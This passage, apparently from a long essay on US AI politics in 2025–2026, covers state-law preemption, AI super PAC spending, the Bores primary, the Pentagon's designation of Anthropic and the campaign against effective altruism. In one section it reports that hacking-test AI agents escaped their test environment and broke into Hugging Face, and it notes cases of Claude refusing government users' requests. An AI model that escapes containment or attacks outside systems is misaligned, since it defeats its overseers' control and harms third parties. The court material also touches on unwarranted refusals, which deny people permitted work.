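The task force's most prominent target was Colorado's law, which the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both challenged in court. Before any judge ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on 14 May, based mostly on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, as saying that Colorado had removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

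On 1 July the FTC asked for comments on its proposed legal theory that a law like Colorado's original one is "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. By late November, no court had ruled on the theory.

Colorado's law was about discrimination, so the administration's decision to target that law fits its complaint about left-wing ideas much better than the capture charge does.

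The main bill in Congress targeted laws like SB 53 more directly. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

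The draft became the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could keep general laws, laws that protect children, and rules for businesses that use AI. The bill would therefore leave most state AI laws in place but restrict the kind that AI safety groups had sponsored.

### The Republicans who defended the states

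Blackburn said she voted against the moratorium because it could let large technology companies continue to exploit children, creators and conservatives. She did not oppose preemption in principle, but she wanted Congress to pass protections for children and privacy first. In December 2025 she proposed a federal law that would have overridden some state laws. She reversed the capture charge by describing the industry that wanted to block state laws as the special interest.

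Josh Hawley of Missouri also argued that states should be free to act while Congress did nothing, and warned that AI would harm workers and children and enrich a few companies. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill requiring developers to submit their most advanced systems to government tests before release, including tests for loss of human control. This requirement was stricter than SB 53 or anything in Biden's order. Hawley is a Christian conservative with no known ties to effective altruism, so his bill is evidence that politicians can come to fear such risks without the movement's influence.

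Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, thought that technology investors were using the president to enrich themselves and driving away his voters. According to Lau and colleagues, he attacked the administration on X after the December order, then deleted the post. Bannon had gone further than Hawley in October 2025, when he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. The statement was organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit at the centre of the donor network that Sacks blamed for public distrust. Bannon made his own accusation of capture against Sacks and his friends.

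Most Republican governors ignored the charge and defended states' right to govern themselves. Ron DeSantis of Florida argued that "an executive order can’t block states". He also called preemption a subsidy to large technology companies, which comes closer to turning the charge against those who made it. Florida's legislature did not pass his proposed AI "bill of rights" in 2026, which shows that Republicans were also divided within state governments.

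The four had different reasons, and only Hawley and Bannon emphasised the dangers that effective altruists worry about most. Yet none of the four accepted Sacks's account of where the state laws came from.

### Two political funds

In August 2025, investors launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future says it opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or help China lead in AI, as well as the politicians who support those policies (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans.

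Its founders copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake spent more than $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Ohio senator Sherrod Brown, and other politicians took it as a warning.

By the end of March 2026, the main committee had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and 99% of it came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million. Nirit Weiss-Blatt had called the AI safety movement "top down" because so much of its money came from four donors, but the description fits the movement's opponents at least as well.

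Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in 2025 (NOTUS (2026)), but Leading the Future itself reported receipts of $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for that year. Some of the difference may be pledges, or money given to an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. By April 2026 the claimed total was more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)).

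Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in response. Their network has three super PACs and a nonprofit, Public First Action, which also keeps its donors secret. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* described the gift as support for candidates. On the day of the gift, the group announced advertisements for Blackburn, who was then running for governor.

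Two months later, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using the money to influence federal elections. Neither side had corrected the earlier reports, which made Public First look richer than it was. In July, Anthropic gave another $20 million and said neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election.

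Even with the restriction, Anthropic's gifts could increase election spending. A nonprofit of this type must keep election work to less than about half of its spending, so the more it spends on education, the more it may spend on elections. The gifts could also free other donors' money for campaigns. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

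Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending, compared the two networks' filings in July 2026:

| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by its super PACs | $75.8 million | $9.2 million |
| Spent for or against candidates | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |
| For Democrats | $7.2 million | $15.6 million |
| For Republicans | $9.3 million | $4.7 million |
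| Against Democrats | $8.0 million | None |
| Against Republicans | None | $98,000 |

Public First appears to have spent more than twice what it raised because super PACs must report large election expenses within a day or two but can name their donors later. The figures also leave out what each side's nonprofit spent on issue ads.

By the election, Public First put its own spending at more than $63 million, and Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The two totals may not cover the same things, but advocates of regulation no longer had less money than their opponents. A later count by Citation Needed found $37.3 million in filings for Leading the Future's network, so the $54 million must include other kinds of spending.

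Both sides concealed a lot. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026), which advocates stricter campaign finance rules, accused Think Big and American Mission of hiding whom they paid by routing nearly all their payments through shell companies.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future spent money against only one candidate, Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. In its first advertisement, the group said that his bill would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules". It then said he was "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" and asked whether that was who should be shaping AI safety for children. The script, as Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quotes it, does not mention effective altruism, which few voters had heard of, although many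 knew about Bankman-Fried's fraud.

Think Big repeated the attack in a leaflet, saying that Bores had received more than $100,000 from Bankman-Fried's political network. TokenPost's *Think Big PAC Targets NY Congressional Candidate Alex Bores Over Sam Bankman-Fried* says that state election filings confirm the figure. But *The Industry That Shared SBF's Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name* (Grigera Naón, 2026) explains that Bankman-Fried's circle had built that network by 2022. Bankman-Fried had been in custody since August 2023, long before Bores introduced the RAISE Act, so he could not have been paying for the bill.

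Leading the Future also attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's donors. Bores said he had left Palantir over its work on immigration enforcement.

Bores's real support from effective altruists was more recent. A super PAC called DREAM NYC spent $2.5 million on his behalf, with money from AI workers and people linked to the movement. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, by a supporter, predicted that he would be a strong champion of laws on "catastrophic and existential risk". The supporter had expected Bores to say little about AI because few voters cared about it, but that expectation changed when Leading the Future made him its main target.

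The attacks then prompted far more spending in support of Bores than Leading the Future spent against him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that groups that favoured AI safety spent more than $19 million. Over $13 million came from Public First's Democratic super PAC and $3.3 million from a group funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic. Think Big had spent $8.16 million, according to Transformer's *Think Big*.

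Bores lost on 23 June, with 35% of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39%. Lasher had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and at least $10 million in backing from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores's chances on the prediction market Kalshi had risen from 10% to 31% since Leading the Future entered the race, so it isn't clear that the attacks hurt him. Lasher told supporters that he would not take his cues "from either of you", meaning the two AI companies (Fortune (2026)).

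The race partly supports both sides of the argument about capture. People with ties to effective altruism and to Anthropic spent heavily to elect the author of a law they liked. But Anthropic's rivals had started the fight, and both candidates wanted AI regulated.

### The results in November 2026

Leading the Future lost donors because of its victory. After the primary, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said through a spokesman that he would not give again.

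Both networks concentrated on the primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 had won seats in Congress when NDTV Profit reported, with two races still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats.

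The Democrats took the House. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws, won seats there with Public First's help. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost a seat her party had considered safe. Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024 had been the model for the attack on Bores. Brown returned to the Senate by campaigning partly on unease about data centres, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

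Neither network can be sure that the candidates it helped will support its positions. Public First's main beneficiaries included Valerie Foushee, one of the Democrats who had objected to putting existential dangers first. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the other network's largest beneficiaries, said during the campaign that AI "could also destroy our kids" and called for federal guardrails.

In Florida, both networks supported Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him, and Public First ran its own, citing his apparent opposition to preemption (Arizona Capitol Times (2026)). Donalds, who had come out in favour of state AI regulation, won.

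Two weeks after the election, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws that protected people less than the bill did. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The same requirement makes it hard for Congress to override SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

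## The administration's conflict with Anthropic

Anthropic's public quarrel with the White House began over its support for state AI laws. A later disagreement over a military contract led to a ban on the company across the federal government.

### The exchange of October 2025

On 13 October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared people today to a child frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who look closely at AI, he wrote, find a real creature that they do not fully understand. He said he was both hopeful and afraid. His main practical suggestion was for the public to press AI companies to disclose more.

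David Sacks responded the next day by accusing Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark had tried to make readers afraid, but had not asked for a rule that would burden smaller rivals. Sriram Krishnan's remarks about the effective altruism lobby widened the attack from one company to a movement. Clark called Sacks's post perplexing and offered to work with him on a federal standard.

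Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later by listing what the company and the administration had in common. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, his list included the company's federal contracts, its support for Trump's AI Action Plan, its hiring of former Trump officials and a shared preference for one national AI standard. He also quoted JD Vance on how AI is both good and bad. Anthropic and the administration still disagreed about whether states should regulate AI until Congress acted.

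By then Sacks had also complained that Anthropic's strategy was to position itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". The two accusations are hard to reconcile, because a company trying to profit from federal rules would normally court the people who write them.

### The uses Anthropic refused

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous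 warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI made possible things that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

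The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command, not a vendor, should set the limits on military use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception. No commander could accept that in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic had suggested the call as a way to relax its limits, which existed only in the contract. The company could not see the military's prompts or enforce its terms technically.

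Both sides then argued their case in public. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary (whom the administration calls the secretary of war), ordered his department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism". That month Amodei published a long essay in which he called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies.

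Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Republicans had accused Biden of overreach for using the same law to ask developers for test results. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

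### "Defective altruism" and the designation

Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, he posted that a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" would never dictate how the military fights, and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that Anthropic and Amodei, "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism,'" had tried to strong-arm the military into submission. He wrote that the terms of service of Anthropic's "defective altruism" would never outweigh the lives of American troops, and that the company's true objective was "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He then ordered the designation and barred every military contractor and supplier from any commercial activity with Anthropic. On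 its face, that order would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower. Hegseth issued it under two laws. Title 10, section 3252 of the US Code, which dates from 2010, lets him exclude a supplier from national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agencies a similar power over a wider range of technology. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products off military systems within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them in defence work. Contractors could still use Claude for other business.

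Civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the housing finance regulator, had already ended their use of Claude in response to Trump's post. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

The department's only analysis of the risk was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result. In it, he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March, the day the company received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

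### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The outcome depended partly on the wording of the two laws.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 supply chain act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, extract data from, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
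| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling on the designation | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026)). In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and exceeded its powers under section 3252. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers.

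To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin took much of her evidence of motive from the officials' words. She quoted Hegseth's phrases about effective altruism, "virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology". She also cited Michael's memorandum, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

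The government answered that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that officials acted only when the company refused the contract term. Lin replied that the two restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon vetted and praised the company, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

She also argued that accepting the term would not have protected Anthropic, because the government's lawyers now said they feared tampering regardless of the contract's terms. That inference is weaker, because at the February meeting Hegseth had threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused to sign.

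The government's technical case had also changed. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access a model once the military had installed it. The government's lawyers did not answer that evidence and argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version before using it.

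The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*). In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. He held that training a model to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" it under the 2018 law, even if the supplier means no harm. He wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared a defence system might "fail to engage" because Anthropic could build its contract terms into Claude through training.

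MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim because the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that under the ruling a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

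Katsas relied partly on cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests. The refusals described in Lin's order are poor evidence about the military version of Claude, because they happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The worry is reasonable, because training influences what any model will refuse to do and no outsider can fully inspect the result. But it applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

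The rulings left Anthropic free of Trump's general ban and of Hegseth's attempt to cut it off from private companies, but still excluded from defence work. On 13 October, it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not yet decided.

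### Mythos and a partial reconciliation

The White House began to change course within six weeks of the ban. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public but would share it with selected organisations so that they could fix their software. Government agencies wanted it for the same purpose, and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was soon using it.

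That month Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met Amodei for talks that both sides called productive. Bessent had publicly ended his department's use of Anthropic's products in March. By late April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation. One source told Axios that the aim was to "save face and bring em back in". Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement law expert at George Washington University, said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* that other agencies did not want to be bound by what was "effectively a failed negotiation by the Pentagon".

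Hegseth did not join the reconciliation, and told Congress the same week that Anthropic was "run by an ideological lunatic". On 3 June, a day after Trump signed the order that followed Mythos, the Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The Commerce Department's export restriction on Fable 5 that month also covered another new model, Mythos 5. The department lifted the restriction a few weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to new safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

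By the autumn, Anthropic was cooperating with parts of the government while fighting the Pentagon in court, and Trump's allies had begun a new round of attacks on Amodei. The officials who wanted Mythos had found that they needed the company even though they had not settled the original disagreement.

### A contract dispute or a punishment

The Pentagon kept doing business with Anthropic after Sacks had denounced it, which is the best evidence that this was a contract dispute. Hegseth's ultimatum concerned one contract term. Trump complained that the company wanted the military to "obey their Terms of Service", which is more a complaint about control than about AI policy. OpenAI and Google both accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work while saying their agreements respected the same two limits. If they are right, the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to a supplier insisting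 on enforcing them.

Lin's conclusion that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic fits the breadth of the measures better than Katsas's does. A contract dispute explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why a housing regulator had to stop using it or why a boot supplier could not use it. Anthropic had offered to leave quietly, but officials announced the punishment on social media the day after Amodei criticised their position, and wrote the justification afterwards. Hegseth's threat to declare the company essential to national security and Michael's hopes for a new contract are also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

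It is less clear why officials made an example of Anthropic. They were angry both that it had refused them and that it had done so publicly, and by late February the two grievances were hard to separate. A private refusal might have led only to a cancelled contract.

The effective altruism label probably did not cause the ban. Trump did not use it in his post, and his complaint about a "woke" company would have been reason enough without it. Hegseth used the label to present Anthropic's doubts about reliability and surveillance law as ideology, though three days earlier he had privately called those doubts understandable. The label later hurt him in Lin's court because it helped to show that he was punishing a viewpoint.

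The two limits also had support outside effective altruism. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the D.C. Circuit case lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, retired military officers and Catholic theologians. Dean Ball, the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, also signed one. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion called *Department of War*, one member wrote that they had "never been more proud" of the movement. Others pointed out that Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons only until they worked reliably, and had not ruled out mass surveillance of foreigners.

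The conflict is also evidence against the commercial version of the capture charge, because Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep two restrictions that its competitors did not insist on enforcing. A cynic could answer that the publicity was valuable, and the government's lawyers pointed to the company's growing revenue that spring. But by then Lin had suspended the measures, which Anthropic could not have counted on when it refused.

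Some of the Pentagon's supporters treated Anthropic's views as relevant. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump urged the D.C. Circuit in November not to rehear the case. The think tank's brief pointed to the company's statements about the dangers of advanced AI, though the government said such speech had played no part in its decision.

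## The 2026 campaign against effective altruism by name

Pete Hegseth mocked effective altruism in February 2026 while arguing about a contract. In September, after people inside the AI industry began asking for slower development, officials and Trump's political allies targeted the movement itself.

### What set the campaign off

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. On 28 July, employees of the leading American AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter asking the government to slow their own companies down. The Stanford Review reported 1,300 signatories.

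On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Four days later Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked the government and the leading companies to coordinate to limit the pace of development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, endorsed it within hours.

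### The official posts

Trump rejected the warnings at once, telling Nvidia's Jensen Huang on 14 September that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). He also posted that the people warning about AI were the ones who had warned about climate change, and that they would turn out to be working for people who did not have America's interests at heart. In the post, quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), Trump did not say who those people were.

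The same week, the Defense Department posted a picture of Trump saluting, with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Most reports attributed the post to the department as a whole, but Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, credits the image to @DoWCTO, the account of the department's chief technology officer. That officer is Emil Michael, who had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic. On 15 September he told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", and the account posted the clip as a warning about effective altruism. Another post said the new frontier of AI belonged to "us" and not to the doomers.

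Michael's department had its own reason to attack Anthropic that week, since it had just lost one of the company's two lawsuits and was awaiting a ruling in the other. But others had already made Michael's argument. The blogger DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, recalls that right-wing influencers on X suspected a campaign soon after Coxon's post, looked into who funded groups such as METR, and kept finding effective altruists.

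Palantir's Shyam Sankar made the same connection on 14 September in his Free Press essay *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, which compared the movement to Lenin's vanguard party. Sankar (2026) called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and said its followers wanted to restrict readers' access to AI. Officials therefore took up a theme already popular with their supporters.

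### The memo and the choice of Amodei

On 24 September Curi and Caputo reported that a memo attacking the movement had been circulating in the White House that week. A political adviser to Trump, whom they did not name, had written it with him in mind. The adviser did not work for the White House, so later references to "a White House memo", such as AFP's, overstate its official standing. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom the adviser described as an important forerunner of the movement, wrote that the memo's title openly presented it as opposition research.

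The adviser's central claim was that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". The adviser also accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. The rest was a list of things likely to offend conservatives, including abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds". The adviser also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, but did not tie anything on the list to him or to Amodei.

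The line about shrimp distorts a real position. Some effective altruists do think the suffering of farmed shrimp matters a great deal, because farmers kill hundreds of billions of them a year. Rethink Priorities, a research group in the movement, has published estimates comparing how strongly different animals can feel pleasure and pain, which is only one of the things people value in a life. DataRepublican reads the estimates as making 32 shrimp, or three chickens, equal to one person, but concedes that the group warns against treating the estimates as absolute ratios of worth. A person can think cheap improvements to shrimp farming are a good use of a donation without preferring a shrimp to a relative.

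Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the adviser named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who "built" the movement's network. That overstates their role, because others founded the movement's organisations, though Dario Amodei was an early signatory of its giving pledge and once advised its largest funder. A source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that he embodied a "globalist approach to innovation". That same week Amodei and Altman had appeared before the UN Security Council, where both supported international safeguards, according to the news agency EFE.

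Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also called for a slower pace. Curi and Caputo's sources said Trump's allies singled out Amodei because his politics and his record on safety made him an easy foil before the midterm elections. The administration had also been fighting him since February, and one senior official recalled advising against a meeting months earlier because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. Musk had just endorsed Amodei's essay and had been warning about AI for over a decade, so anyone honestly looking for the source of the alarm would have had to include him.

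Nolan and Forlini see the attacks as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. They add that officials feared a slowdown would help China and bring down a stock market that depended on AI companies.

### How allied outlets took it up

Conservative newspapers had been investigating the movement since at least the spring. In May the New York Post called it "cult-like" and claimed it had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in major newsrooms. Awesome Capital's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026) reproduces part of the report. The Post's description of the movement was confused, since it called effective altruists progressive but said they considered government welfare and foreign aid inefficient. The blogger benthams, who admires the movement, replied in *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece* that nearly every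 sentence of the report was wrong.

Humans First was a campaign that appealed to Trump's supporters against "Big Tech billionaires". That month, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced it to a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early money from Open Philanthropy, a Facebook co-founder's foundation. The campaign's conservative organiser, Amy Kremer, told the paper that left and right worked too differently for the idea to succeed. Voters who heard the campaign's populist message had good reason to want to know who had helped pay for it.

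In September the New York Post reported on METR because Amodei had proposed letting its evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Arvinte (2026) relayed the findings to Romanian readers in *„Altruismul Eficient”, ideologia „Woke” și schemele șefilor AI*. METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, who shared a home with Amodei when both worked at OpenAI and was later one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Christiano's wife, Ajeya Cotra, works at METR.

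This is a fair objection to Amodei's choice of evaluator, even though METR takes no money from AI companies. A chief executive should not be able to pick inspectors from his own circle. But Arvinte then described METR's staff as "woke" radicals who would regulate AI. Being allowed to examine a company's work does not give evaluators the power to tell the company what to do.

Other outlets added more labels than facts. The Daily Caller called the movement "The AI Doomsday Cartel". Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* called it a secular cult. It dwelt on Singer's views about newborn infants and on a 2015 article in which William MacAskill and Amanda Askell argued that killing predators such as lions could reduce animal suffering. In November, *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, published in the student publication The Harvard Salient, complained that the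 movement pays recent graduates to recruit undergraduates, and accused these organisers of posing as students. Paid campus organisers are common in politics and religion, but posing as students would be deceptive. The article gives no figure for what it calls "massive amounts of money".

### The Stanford Review's claim of a premeditated effort

The Stanford Review made the most detailed accusation. It claimed to have evidence that effective altruists had made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, and it presented the summer's events as one connected series. Most of the ties it lists are public record, but there is much less evidence that people planned the events together.

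| Event | Tie that the Review reports | Evidence of planning |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI bills in Congress, 23 July | Both sponsors' campaigns list Anthropic among their top contributors | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | Two nonprofits with links to the movement supported the letter | Yes, and the organisers disclosed it |
| METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack, 26 August | The founders, authors and main donors have links to the movement | None beyond the joint report |
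| Coxon's resignation, 8 September | A lawyer for one of those nonprofits was among the first to repost him | Yes, for the publicity |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | He once lived and worked with Paul Christiano, whose research centre gave rise to METR | None |

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended FRONTIER Act the same day. But Obernolte had published his draft in June, before the attack. His bill would also stop states from passing the kind of law that AI safety groups had sponsored. Companies cannot legally give directly to candidates for Congress, so a list that ranks Anthropic as a contributor must count gifts from its employees or a political committee.

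**The letter.** The two nonprofits were Encode and Guidelight AI Standards. Guidelight's Page Hedley has clear ties to effective altruism, including a post at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that advises donors. The Review adds that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation, but the foundation collapsed in 2022 and Hedley joined Longview in 2024.

The evidence on his colleague Steven Adler is weaker. Adler had worked at an institute founded by Jason Crawford, whom the Review calls an effective altruist but who is best known for promoting faster technological progress. The Review also treats Adler's donation to a super PAC in the Public First network as a link to Anthropic's money, but Anthropic had barred Public First from spending that money on federal elections. In any case, 1,300 employees each had to decide whether to sign.

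The Review notes that one of Redwood's founders once dated Caroline Ellison, who went to prison for her part in the FTX fraud. That has no bearing on whether the report on the attack was accurate. OpenAI published its own account of the attack the same day, as Fortune reported in August, so the public did not depend on effective altruists to learn what had happened.

The Review has real evidence about Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes, including those of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster of AI catastrophe. Some of these people almost certainly knew about the post in advance.

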